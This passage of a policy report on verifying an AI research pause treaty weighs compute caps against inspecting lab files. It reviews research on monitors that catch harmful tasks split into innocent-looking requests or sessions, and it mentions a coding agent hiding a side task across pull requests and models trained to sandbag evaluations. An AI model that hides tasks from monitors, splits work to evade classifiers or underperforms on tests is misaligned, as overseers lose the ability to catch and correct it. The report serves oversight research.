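Inspectors need a laboratory's files only if useful research can be done with little computation. If a handful of chips is enough to show that a new training method works, someone will have to read what the jobs contain. If it takes a large run, a limit on the size of runs would stop the research, and companies could keep their code and messages private.

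### Thirty-six innovations

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, made the first attempt to measure this. Barnett, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, listed 36 improvements to pre-training used in Meta's Llama 3 or the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, two leading models that anyone can download. For each one, he added up the operations used to train every model for the paper that introduced it, including comparison runs. He also recorded the speed of the researchers' hardware. By his count, training for the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, all on one machine with eight chips.

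Scher then asked how many of the 36 innovations could still have been developed under a strict compute cap. Eighteen fall below a cap on total operations of around 10²¹ FLOP, his estimate of what OpenAI needed to train GPT-2 in 2019. A cap of eight H100s would also have ruled out only about half. The MIRI draft requires approval only for single runs above 10²² FLOP, and 24 of the innovations used less than that in total. The largest took 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the 10²⁴ at which the draft forbids training.

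Nine of the innovations needed almost no operations. Most of these are faster ways to compute the same result, so researchers can check them in a few steps without training a whole model. Some still need a lot of hardware. Researchers tested one method for dividing a model among chips on the equivalent of about 480 H100s, which a cap on hardware would have prevented but a cap on operations would not.

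Barnett's estimates could be too low, because published papers leave out failed experiments and often the later tests at full scale, or too high, because the researchers had plenty of chips and little reason to economize. Barnett expects that under a cap they would run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner. He covers only pre-training methods that developers of open models described in public. The result for eight H100s is the weaker of the two, because he found hardware speeds for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and the 13 missing ones include nine of the eleven that took the most operations.

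The finding also averages over a decade in which experiments grew. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 took more than 6 × 10²² FLOP. Excluding innovations that needed almost no operations, the amount rose about 2.5-fold a year, and if that continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. This growth would help people who want to limit only measurable things. But teams with faster hardware also used more operations, so part of the growth probably reflects the hardware researchers had rather than what their experiments needed.

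### A hundred seconds at a large site

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) puts the capacity of sixteen H100s at 15,840 trillion FLOP a second, or 990 trillion each. At a declared site with 10,000 of them, the chips could at best perform

10,000 × 990 × 10¹² = 9.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second.

They would finish 10²¹ FLOP in about 101 seconds, which is 0.12% of a day.

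| Work | FLOP | Time on 10,000 H100s at peak | Share of one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run in the transformer paper | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 4 seconds | 0.005% |
| Ceiling for half of Barnett's innovations | 10²¹ | 101 seconds | 0.12% |
| Largest run without approval in the MIRI draft | 10²² | 17 minutes | 1.2% |
| Barnett's most expensive innovation | 3.9 × 10²³ | 11 hours | 45% |
| Limit on a single run in the MIRI draft | 10²⁴ | 28 hours | 117% |

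Chips never sustain their peak speed, but even at a quarter of it, the site would need less than seven minutes for 10²¹ FLOP. A tally of the site's total use would not reveal such a short job, and workload classification would not expose it either if the operator logged it as a small fine-tuning run.

A whole research program uses much more computation than one experiment. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) counted the computation behind Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit. The final training runs took 1.49 million chip-hours. Everything before them, including failed runs and searches for good settings, took 6.85 million, or 82% of the total. This earlier work would keep 10,000 chips busy for about four weeks, or 8% of a year. An inspector who compared a company's chip use with its products might notice if 8% of a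 year's use was unexplained, but not if a hundred seconds was.

Most of a program's computation goes into a minority of its runs. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu et al., 2026) uses the logs of 3,534 training runs from Kyutai, a French laboratory that spent nine months building a speech model called Moshi. About 13% of the runs used nearly 89% of the computation. The paper's figures imply an average of roughly 250 chip-days for each of these runs and less than five for each of the rest. On H100s at peak speed, that would be about 2 × 10²² and 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Under the MIRI draft, Kyutai would have needed approval for many of the larger runs and hardly any of the smaller ones.

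### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give the main reason to doubt that small experiments are enough. They measure the gain from a new method as the factor by which it reduces the operations needed to reach a given level of performance, and this factor can change with scale. For most of the changes they tested, it was about the same at every scale, so a researcher could test such a change on a small model and trust the result. Each of these changes reduced the operations needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten.

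Two changes, by contrast, gave larger gains at larger scales. The first was the move to the transformer from the LSTM, the design that many earlier language models used. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from adopting even an early transformer. The second was a new rule for dividing extra computation between a bigger model and more training text. OpenAI researchers had proposed a rule in 2020 that gave too little weight to text, partly because they had worked with small models, and DeepMind corrected it in 2022 with its Chinchilla models. The two rules are about equally efficient in small runs, but the Chinchilla rule is more efficient in large ones. Together, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule account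 for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

Gundlach and colleagues trained only small models, with at most 29 million parameters, so their figures for 2023 are extrapolations. The two changes still account for most of the gains if the estimated difference in scaling between the LSTM and the transformer is off by a quarter in either direction. They conclude that limits on computation would make such methods harder to discover as well as harder to use. Some methods might look worse than existing ones until someone tried them in a large run.

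Barnett's figures show that the same two advances took very different amounts of compute. The transformer paper used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the architecture's advantage was already visible at that scale. An earlier estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite puts the advantage at 20-fold to 50-fold at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. A hidden team could therefore have found the transformer with a few seconds of a large site's computing time. The Chinchilla work took about 10²³ FLOP, and small experiments had given misleading results. Barnett's finding that half of all innovations took little compute counts every innovation equally, so it is weak evidence about whether the most valuable ones did.

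Researchers at large companies use both kinds of experiment. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said that his colleagues try ideas at small scale, retest the promising ones at medium scale, and then run larger experiments on those that still look good before adding them to the final recipe. He thought it very helpful to test 100,000 ideas on a problem a thousandth of the full size. If the full-size run were at the MIRI draft's limit, each test would take 10²¹ FLOP. The 10,000-chip site could run one test in 101 seconds and all 100,000 in about 117 days.

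A company could therefore hide a few dozen good guesses, but not an exhaustive search. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, joked in the same interview that a brilliant idea that is certain to work has a 2% chance of working. At that rate, a team would need about fifty attempts for one success, which would take under an hour and a half of the site's time.

The operator's difficulty begins after an idea succeeds at small scale. The operator then has to use the new method in a large run, and inspectors would see the code of any run above 10²² FLOP. Training a leading model takes far more compute than that. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, from the start of training to the evaluation of the result. An operator could try to spread such a run across small hidden sites, but MIRI estimates that a secret network would need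 tens of thousands of them, each visited by technicians who might report it.

Much useful validation is smaller than that. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to choose the mixture of text for training a model, first trained 7,168 tiny models, using between 0.2 and 2.6 chip-hours each. It then trained 44 larger models, which together used almost four times as much computation as all the tiny ones. Even the largest of these runs, at about 1,700 chip-hours, used at most 6 × 10²¹ FLOP if the chips are about as fast as an H100. The whole project, including preliminary work and failed jobs, used about 51,000 chip-hours, or five hours at the 10,000-chip site. A company that wanted a better small model could test its method and confirm the result without needing approval. It would be exposed only when it used the method to train a large model.

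The failed experiments that *LinMix* omits took only about half as much computation as the ones it reports. If that is typical, Barnett's reliance on published experiments does not change his conclusion much, because the innovations he studied differ by factors of thousands in the computation they required.

### When AI agents do the research

Scher points out that most AI research currently needs both skilled people and chips, but will need only chips once AI systems are good enough at it. A company that splits a banned project among its staff has to rely on dozens of people not to tell each other what they are working on. If AI agents did the work, only one or two people might know the whole plan. Inspectors would have fewer people to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers, whom Scher considers one of the best sources on covert projects.

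With AI agents, a project could run more jobs with fewer people. Kyutai's researchers started about 13 training runs a day. If agents let a similar team start ten times as many, inspectors would have 130 entries a day from one mid-sized project, plus the logs of the agents' own sessions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's report in July that the share of its research computation going to internal coding agents and similar tools had grown 100-fold in six months. It also cites a report by Anthropic staff that each engineer merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

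These are the companies' own figures, and neither measures how much research got done. But they suggest that inspectors would struggle to define normal activity, because a baseline from January could be useless by July. A few banned sessions would also be harder to find among so many permitted ones.

Agents would probably speed up small experiments most. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with work that takes few resources to check, such as making a model run more efficiently, than with work that takes many, such as designing new architectures. Shazeer likewise said that automation speeds up everything except experiments at the largest scale. A company with capable agents could therefore test many more ideas in experiments too small to fall under a limit on computation, but it would still need about as many large runs.

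Agents at the declared site would leave a record of their reasoning, but a model small enough to run on consumer hardware could plan experiments elsewhere. Scher thinks such models are considerably harder to detect than human researchers.

### What would settle the question

Nobody has published a study of how much of an AI research program needs large runs. Kyutai's logs come closest, but they record what a team did with the chips it had, so they can't show whether the researchers could have dropped a bad idea after a run a tenth the size. The López-Rauhut analysis also covers only one speech model, and the group warns against generalizing its numbers.

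Less is known about the largest companies. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024, but note that it is unclear what those experiments were and ask companies to publish a breakdown. They also suggest giving research teams random amounts of staff and computing power to see which matters more. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. An earlier attempt to answer this from prices and spending was inconclusive.

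Those studies would show whether chips limit research overall, but to choose between limiting computation and reading content, negotiators need to know how large an experiment has to be before its result can be trusted. A company could take every idea it adopted or rejected in a year and find the smallest run that would have led it to the same decision. If 10²¹ FLOP was enough for most decisions, a limit on large runs would leave most of the research untouched, and inspectors would have to read files. If results often reversed between 10²¹ and 10²³ FLOP, a limit set between those sizes would achieve much of what Article VIII is meant to achieve, without anyone having to judge a run's purpose.

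Such a study would need records of rejected ideas, which companies guard because rivals could use them to avoid the same mistakes. The Allen Institute and Kyutai already share much of their data and could run one on their own models, though the results might differ for frontier models.

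## Whether reviewing jobs together catches split work in tests

If most banned research needs only small experiments, inspectors will have to read what the jobs contain and recognize a project from its parts. The closest tests of that skill come from research on detecting misuse of chatbots and AI agents. Splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking requests generally defeats checks that read one request at a time. Monitors that read requests together do better, but they still flag too many honest users for a treaty to rely on them alone.

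In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested three safety classifiers on DecompBench, their benchmark of 253 harmful tasks, such as stealing data or falsifying audit records. Each task divides into about six parts on average. The classifiers read every part alone and labeled about 97% of the parts harmless. If a classifier had an independent 3% chance of flagging each part, it would flag at least one part of a six-part task about 17% of the time. DecompBench contains only harmful tasks, so it gives no false-positive rate, and the classifiers might flag honest work just as often. Kothamasu and colleagues mainly studied whether agents would refuse the work. They did not test a monitor that reads the parts together, and they leave defenses to later research.

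### Choosing what to remember

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested such monitors. It is a revised version of the paper that compared keeping a user's latest requests with keeping the most suspicious ones. Its test set, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, contains questions that a weak model gets wrong, that a strong model with safeguards refuses, and that strong models without safeguards can answer. An attacker benefits from using the guarded model only on questions like these. Out of 4,800 candidates, 50 biology questions passed every filter, along with some on cybersecurity.

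The harmless requests came from an older set of questions on similar subjects, which leading models answer freely. The similarity makes the test harder than most, and more like a research laboratory, where permitted and banned work would use the same vocabulary. Results are mostly reported as AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. A standard safety classifier that read one request at a time reached 0.60 on split tasks. Training it on examples of the same attack raised its AUC to 0.76.

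Next, they had monitors judge users instead of individual requests. Each simulated user had made between 10 and 400 requests. The monitor that read only the latest requests failed when few of them were harmful, so the researchers also tested one that kept the 30 most suspicious. When a large language model read the requests, this change raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. With the smaller, specially trained classifier, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. So besides more history, the monitor needed a way to select the relevant requests and a capable model to interpret them.

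An AUC of 0.86 can still mean a low catch rate when the false-positive rate is kept low. If the scores of harmful and harmless users followed two bell curves of equal width, a classifier with that AUC would catch about 60% of harmful users at a false-positive rate of 10%, but only about 21% at a rate of 1%. The real curves probably have other shapes, so these figures are only a guide. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues also found that a large enough share of harmless requests considerably raised false positives for every classifier they tried.

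### Reading the whole conversation

Chen and colleagues proposed "lightweight sequential monitors" in 2025. Each time a new request arrives, a cheap model rereads the requests so far and estimates the chance that together they serve a harmful goal. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) reuse that work's data and prompts in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They report that Chen and colleagues found that the method stays strong even with cheap models, and that mixing in unrelated harmless requests makes harm harder to recognize.

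For their own benchmark, Pramod and colleagues took 582 harmful and 583 harmless sequences from the 2025 data. The harmful ones have between 3 and 13 requests, usually about seven. One language model acted as the agent carrying out the requests and simulated the agent's tools. Monitors scored the conversations for suspicion from 1 to 10, and each flagged a conversation once a score passed a threshold. The thresholds let each monitor flag at most 10% of the harmless conversations.

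| What the monitor read | Harmful conversations caught | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | 78% | 33% |
| Everything so far, judging the purpose of the tasks together | 96% | 17% |
| Everything so far, judging only the agent's current action | 94% | 43% |
| Passages that another model had picked from everything so far | 93% | 50% |
| Requests and tool outputs so far, with a prompt from the 2025 work | 94% | 14% |

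A flag counted as timely if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. The two percentages in the same table row can come from different thresholds, because Pramod and colleagues chose the best threshold for each measure.

Here, seeing the whole history did help, raising the catch rate from 78% to 96%. The monitors did almost as well when they judged only the agent's actions. But nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An inspector who opened the files at that point would find nothing wrong and might clear the project.

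The monitors also had trouble distinguishing discussion of harm from harmful actions. In one check, the agent refused at the point where it would otherwise have taken its first harmful step. On most of the models tested, monitors meant to judge only actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations. The equivalent in a research log would be a team that discusses a banned method and then drops it because it is banned.

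These were short conversations, and nobody was trying to fool the monitors. Pramod and colleagues warn that a good score is not evidence of robustness against a deliberate adversary. They also cite an experiment by Hills and colleagues (2026) that comes closer to a research log. A coding agent spread a hidden side task over several pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). Monitors that were only shown more history missed it, and only a monitor that tracked how suspicious signs built up caught it. They also cite Arike and colleagues (2026), who found that monitors often do better when they see less.

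A monitor that reads everything can catch a split task in a conversation of a few dozen messages, but this is weak evidence that it could do so in a log of thousands of jobs. In a log of 1,000 jobs of equal length, rereading everything after each new job would also mean reading about 500 times as much text as reading each job once. Inspectors could reduce this by rereading the log only after each batch of jobs.

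### Linking separate sessions

Brown and colleagues' similarity-based monitor had the hardest task in these tests, because its attackers spread their work over many user accounts. The researchers hid attacks on computer-security exercises among recordings of ordinary coding and web-browsing agents. They counted an attack as caught, or an honest conversation as a false positive, if the monitor refused any request in it. They compared the monitor with a single-session monitor that used the same language model.

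| Honest conversations for each one from an attack | Monitor that links sessions | Single-session monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81% to 87% caught, 2.4% to 3.1% false positives | 75% caught, 2.7% false positives |
| 100 | 66% caught, 1.5% false positives | 55% caught, 1.5% false positives |

Linking sessions raised the catch rate by about 11 percentage points in the harder setting. When Brown and colleagues made the linking monitor more sensitive there, it caught 85% of attacks with a false positive rate of 4.3%, compared with 9.0% for the single-session monitor at the same catch rate. But both settings are much more favorable for detection than a declared site would be, since prohibited jobs there might be one in many thousands. The advantage of linking narrowed as honest traffic grew.

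The kind of history again mattered more than the amount. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate stopped rising after roughly the first 8,000 tokens.

It is also unclear how long a monitor should keep suspicious activity in memory. An early version of Brown and colleagues' monitor kept ambiguous sessions too long, which caused many false alarms, so they changed how it stored and ranked them. Isak and Dressman use an inventory of components that never expires, and found that simpler ways of compressing a user's history lost the relevant signal when the history was noisy. A research project lasts for months, so a treaty monitor would need a long memory, but this would also cause more false alarms.

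### Five prohibited projects among ten thousand

Even a good monitor would raise mostly false alarms, because nearly all the projects it reviewed would be honest. Suppose declared sites run 10,000 projects, five of them prohibited, and a monitor catches 80% of prohibited projects and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

- prohibited projects caught: 5 × 0.80 = 4
- honest projects flagged: 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100.

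Inspectors would have about 104 flagged projects, and only 4% of them would be prohibited. The same calculation with measured rates gives a worse result:

| Monitor | Catch rate | False positives | Prohibited projects caught, out of 5 | Honest projects flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed | 80% | 1% | 4.0 | 100 | 3.8% |
| Links sessions (Brown and colleagues) | 65.8% | 1.47% | 3.3 | 147 | 2.2% |
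| Same, more sensitive | 85.0% | 4.30% | 4.3 | 430 | 1.0% |
| Reads whole conversation (Pramod and colleagues) | 95.6% | up to 10% | 4.8 | up to 1,000 | about 0.5% |

The second row is the fairest guide because its test had the most honest traffic. That monitor's flags have a likelihood ratio of about 45, but about 98% of them are still wrong.

The true figures could be considerably worse, because Brown and colleagues counted false positives per conversation, and a project contains many conversations. If an honest project had 50 conversations, each with an independent 1.47% chance of a false alarm, the monitor would flag 52% of honest projects at least once, or more than 5,000 of them. False alarms would tend to cluster within projects, which would reduce that number, but inspectors would still have to set the threshold per project rather than per conversation.

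For half the flags to be correct at an 80% catch rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.04%. Some monitors could not reach that at any threshold. A monitor that gives 2% of honest records its maximum score, for example, can't flag any record without flagging those 2% too. Pramod and colleagues dropped one design that gave the maximum score to about a quarter of the harmless conversations. Their benchmark could not confirm a rate of 0.04%, because it measured false positives on about 525 harmless conversations, and a single false alarm among them is a rate of 0.19%.

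Inspectors could still use such a monitor to decide which projects to look at more closely. A second check with the same 80% and 1% rates, and with errors independent of the first, would leave about three prohibited projects and one honest one. With the measured rates of 65.8% and 1.47%, it would leave about two of each. Independence is a strong assumption, because a cover story that fools the first check may well fool the second. Talking to the team, or checking records that the operator did not write, would be a better second check than having another model read the same files.

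Three inspectors could check all 150 flagged projects in about a year if each project took one inspector a week. But the 147 honest teams would have to open their files to a rival's inspectors, which skeptics think governments will refuse to allow.

### Limiting what each answer gives away

A regulator might hope to avoid false alarms by allowing every request but limiting how much each answer can contribute to a prohibited goal. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, worked out what this would cost for a chatbot. They measure how much an answer helps someone with a harmful question by the change in that person's confidence in the correct answer. If the confidence was p before and is p′ afterward, the leakage is

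p′ × ln(p′ ÷ p).

A rise from 10% to 90% gives 0.9 × ln 9, or about 2.0. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold but gives only about 0.02, because the person still knows almost nothing.

Now suppose the provider guarantees that no single answer leaks more than ε on average, whoever asks. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the total leakage from k answers satisfies

total leakage ≤ kε + a term for how the answers depend on each other.

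The second term is zero if the answers are independent of each other, given what the person already believes. The ceiling on the total then grows in proportion to the number of answers, so to guarantee a total of at most 1 over 100 answers, the provider has to limit each answer to 0.01.

One way to cap expected leakage at 0.01 is to return a blank reply at random. If the most revealing answer would leak 0.5, the provider can reply properly only 2% of the time (0.01 ÷ 0.5), and honest users get 2% of the usual benefit from any request covered by the rule. Smarter mechanisms could do better, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that under any of them, an honest user can learn a lot only if the knowledge they want is different enough from the harmful knowledge, or if the answer would steer a malicious person toward a harmless conclusion.

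The theorem applies only loosely to a treaty log. It assumes that the provider protects each answer without knowing what came before, as a provider must if people can open new accounts. Inspectors with a complete log would know about the first 99 jobs when they looked at the 100th, so they could tighten the rules for only those projects that came close to the limit. The calculation also requires someone to specify the harmful question and its answer in advance, which nobody can do for a training method that doesn't exist yet. And when a company runs experiments on its own chips, no provider controls its access to the results.

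The trade-off does carry over. Most of the burden of any strict rule about individual jobs would fall on the honest work that most resembles prohibited research. Under Article VIII, that would include efforts to make existing products cheaper to train, whose ordinary experiments could reveal something about banned methods.

### How treaty logs differ from chat traffic

Inspectors at a declared site would have some advantages over an AI provider. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues have to assume that a company can trace all of a user's requests to that user, but Kothamasu and colleagues object that an attacker may use several accounts or several companies' models. A treaty log avoids this problem because it names the operator. The log's links between jobs are also a better guide than similarity. The monitor of Brown and colleagues works when the parts of an attack resemble each other, but the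 parts of one research project, such as preparing data and testing a model, may not.

The badly timed flags that Pramod and colleagues found would matter less too, because inspectors could wait and judge a whole project at once.

Even a complete log may not reveal prohibited work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all the data that enters and leaves a cluster, but leaves open how to check whether the declared work follows the rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* likewise lists reliable classification of work beyond "training" and "inference" as an unsolved research problem. A complete log of one site can also miss parts of a project done elsewhere. Scher expects that a violator might do restricted research on secret chips and use monitored chips for the large training run, because the monitored chips provide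 most of the computing power.

The bigger difficulty is that the prohibited research would be new, while every benchmark here starts from harms already identified. Brown and colleagues used security exercises with known solutions and told the monitor that such exercises were forbidden. Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses includes only questions whose answers several strong models agreed on. Pramod and colleagues note that nobody can list all harmful aims in advance, so they think benchmark results probably overstate how much safety a monitor provides in real use.

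A monitor that separates attacks on computer systems from routine coding can also rely partly on subject matter, which would be little help at an AI laboratory. In Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, both kinds of question came from the same fields, so its AUC of 0.60 for single requests is probably a better guide to how much one job would reveal than the higher scores elsewhere.

Finally, the operator writes the code, comments and project descriptions that the monitor reads. Chatbot users also choose their own words, but the AI provider keeps the record of what its model did. An operator could employ people for years to make its descriptions consistent with its work, while the six people who attacked Brown and colleagues' monitor had two months.

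Linking jobs would probably also help with treaty logs, and may help more there because the links would be better. The catch rates probably would not carry over, because the 66% rate, at 1.5% false positives, was measured against attackers with a known goal. For a government that wants to hide new research, that rate is more likely to be too high than too low.

### A test on real research records

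None of these experiments used an AI laboratory's records, and there is no known published test that did. The pull-request experiment is the closest, but it involved an AI agent hiding a side task rather than an organization hiding a research program.

A company or a group of universities could run the missing test without waiting for a treaty. Several laboratories would give a review team the complete logs and files of their ordinary projects. The organizers would then choose a harmless kind of training improvement, treat it as banned, and pay research teams in those laboratories to develop it, some openly and others in secret. The secret teams would know how the monitor worked, as a rival state probably would. They would be paid only if their method worked and nobody caught them, so they couldn't earn the money by hiding a project that produced nothing.

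The reviewers would not know how many staged projects there were, or which method the organizers had chosen until the review began. They would fix their thresholds on records from other laboratories, and count errors per project. To find out what actually helps, they would compare five versions of the review:

- each job alone
- all of a team's jobs in order
- jobs linked by shared code, data and models
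- linked jobs along with the team's notes and messages
- linked jobs without any of the descriptions that the team wrote.

The difference between the last two would show how much the monitor depends on the operator's account. The organizers should also repeat the test with a kind of improvement that the monitor's designers had never considered, since that is the case that matters most for a treaty.

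Measuring a catch rate near 80% to within ten percentage points would take about 60 hidden projects. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 1% would take about 300 honest projects with no false alarms. Showing that it is below 0.04% would take about 7,500, which is probably more than a group of volunteers could supply, so the test would have to include the second check that follows a flag. Some honest projects might use the "banned" method by accident, and the organizers would have to examine those individually instead of counting them as errors.

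If reviewing jobs together caught most of the hidden projects at a false-positive rate of about 1%, and reviewing them one at a time did not, inspectors would have a strong reason to ask for access to files. If the catch rate fell close to the false-positive rate once the teams knew how the monitor worked, more access to the same files would not help much. Negotiators would then have to rely on witnesses or on limits that inspectors can check with instruments.

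## Whether the permitted labels can be told from prohibited research

Linking jobs helps inspectors when an operator has split a project across several jobs, but it helps much less when a single job fits two descriptions. For example, an engineer who measures how well a new model writes software may want to know whether the model is dangerous or whether last month's change to its training worked, and will often learn both. The operator may not have lied about the job's purpose, but the log allows only one category per job.

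Most of these cases fall under safety evaluation, product work or fine-tuning, which are all among the technologies that Vaynman and Volpe call hard to tell apart. The MIRI draft complicates this by defining restricted research by its effect, regardless of the researcher's intent. A safety team acting in good faith could therefore do restricted research, and a product team could set out to do it and fail. Inspectors can find evidence of purpose in a log that shows who received a result and what they did with it, but the size of the work and the novelty of the method are better evidence of its effect.

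### Safety evaluation

To find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, evaluators need to see the best it can do. They try better prompts, give it tools, and sometimes train it further on the kind of task they are worried about. Without these steps, the model may score low on a task it could do. But methods that raise a model's score in a test may also make it more useful, so evaluators learn things that developers want to know.

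*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, contains a good example. The group, which forecasts AI progress, wants auditors to measure the abilities of companies' internal models, but worries that a company might train its models to do badly on the tests. One of its remedies is to fine-tune the models on AI research tasks and see whether they improve. This fine-tuning produces a model that is better at AI research.

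An inspector would want to know what happened to that model afterward. If the evaluators reported a score and deleted the model, no later job would load a file with its fingerprint. The log would show a training team's reuse of the model or the set of practice tasks, but not advice passed on in conversation.

Reuse is strong evidence only if honest evaluations rarely lead to it, and honest evaluators sometimes discover something useful too. Suppose the company's next model uses techniques from 60% of disguised evaluation projects and 5% of honest ones, a likelihood ratio of 12. If five of 10,000 projects are prohibited, seeing the reuse would raise the probability that a project is prohibited from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 170. Inspectors would also see the reuse only after the company had benefited from the research.

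### Product work

Companies constantly try to make their models cheaper and faster to run. The MIRI draft's list of restricted research does not mention this work, but Scher and colleagues write in their notes that the ban would have to cover the algorithms used in pre-training, later training and inference. An engineer who halves the cost of answering customers' questions would probably comply with the list but violate the ban described in the notes.

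They include inference because halving the computation per answer lets the same chips run twice as many AI agents, among them agents that do research. Reinforcement learning would then need less computation too, because most of it is inference. Most of the innovations that Barnett found to need almost no computation were such speedups, and in a log they would have looked like product optimization.

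The AI Futures Project finds the same problem with the strictest rule it considers, which would have companies use all their computing power to serve customers. It expects people to keep making inference more efficient even then, and counts this among the rule's biggest pitfalls.

Inspectors could rerun a sample of queries to check whether a change left the model's answers the same. If it did, the change made the model cheaper to run but not more capable, which a narrow ban would allow and a broad one would not. Tracing the change through the logs would help less than it does for evaluations. A company that finds a faster way to run its models will use it for both customers and research, so the logs of honest and dishonest operators would look the same.

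### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning for customers is easier to tell from research on methods. A team adapting a model for customers usually keeps its method and changes the data, since each customer brings different documents and wants different behavior, while a team testing a method varies the method on the same data so that it can compare results. An inspector could identify either pattern by using the log's fingerprints of code and data to see which one changes across a series of runs.

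This test has exceptions. An engineer with one demanding customer may try five methods on the same data, and a company might test a new method on a real customer's data and then deliver the improved model. That second job would be both product work and research. The customer's contract would show that the company did product work, but it wouldn't rule out research.

The MIRI draft lets the treaty's staff look at the training data for runs that need approval, under rules that protect personal information and trade secrets. They could see whether the data came from a customer. Fine-tuning runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval, so an inspector would have only the fingerprints unless the treaty gave wider access.

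For each label, some findings would point toward restricted research:

| Evidence | Safety evaluation | Product work | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later use | The next model's training uses techniques from the test | Research runs use the change, and no product ever does | The method returns in training runs for unrelated models |
| Who received the result | The training team, with no report to safety staff or outside evaluators | Only researchers | No customer, or one who never used the model |
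| Scale | Many more variants than the safety question needs | Trials on models much larger than any the company sells | The same test at several model sizes, to see whether the gain grows |
| Method | New training code written to raise the score | An unpublished algorithm where a known one would have met the target | The code changes from run to run and the data do not |

Scale is the weakest row in the table, because Barnett's figures suggest that a restricted experiment can be as small as a permitted one. Novelty is more useful, but to judge it a reviewer has to know what counts as new in an industry that publishes less and less. Every entry in the table can also have an innocent explanation, so inspectors would look for several together, ideally comparing them with a plan the operator had registered in advance.

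### Plans that reward the labels

Recent proposals for slowing AI development would give companies more to gain by labeling prohibited research as permitted work. The AI Futures Project suggests that the US government require each frontier company to devote minimum shares of its computing power to serving outside customers and to safety research. Its example figures are 70% and 25%, which would leave at most 5% for everything else, including training new models.

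A company would then have a strong motive to describe other research as safety work, because relabeling research it was already doing would be much easier than finding enough new safety work to fill the quota. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites an estimate by Anthropic that safety took about 6% of its research computation. That is at most 6% of all its computation, so Anthropic would have to do at least four times as much safety work to reach 25%.

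The quota for customers also has loopholes. The AI Futures Project notes that an outside company could use a model to generate training data and sell it back to the developer, or the developer could train on records of its customers' conversations. In both cases the computation really would have served a customer. The group proposes that companies agree not to buy data generated by AI elsewhere or train on anything saved while serving customers, and that auditors with nearly the access of an employee check this.

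The group thinks regulators would find it very hard to tell safety research from capabilities research, because companies know more than regulators do and most projects will probably involve both. It proposes making companies publish the code and results of everything they run on the safety quota, with limited exceptions, so that regulators don't have to make the distinction. A company that used the quota for capabilities research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor.

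If all the code became public, researchers would avoid using the company's best models and methods in safety experiments, making the experiments less relevant to real systems. The AI Futures Project would therefore let companies withhold some things, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and let auditors approve further deletions as long as any progress in capabilities was still published. It would start with a quota of about 5%, low enough to do no harm even if companies effectively used all of it for capabilities, and raise it only if the arrangement worked.

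This remedy suits a country that wants to remove its companies' private incentive. It fits badly with Article VIII, which forbids anyone to publish banned research. Under a treaty that tried to stop the whole field from advancing, a published training method would be worse than a secret one, since anyone could use it. The AI Futures Project's own plan for an international deal would instead make all AI research public, partly to make verification easier. Negotiators would have to choose between the two approaches, because a published result can't be contained.

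The group also considers letting companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors would have to decide from a model's activity whether it was helping with AI research, which the group thinks is feasible with some practice. The group would like exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

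Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are less sure that slowing down is worth the drawbacks. If automated AI research did cross a danger threshold, they would encourage companies to move resources out of the riskiest research and into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Their think tank, the Institute for Progress, lists inference and the development of new applications among the possible uses for those resources. Companies would again gain by labeling risky research as one of the encouraged uses, and somebody would have to check the labels.

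### Safety work that speeds up capabilities

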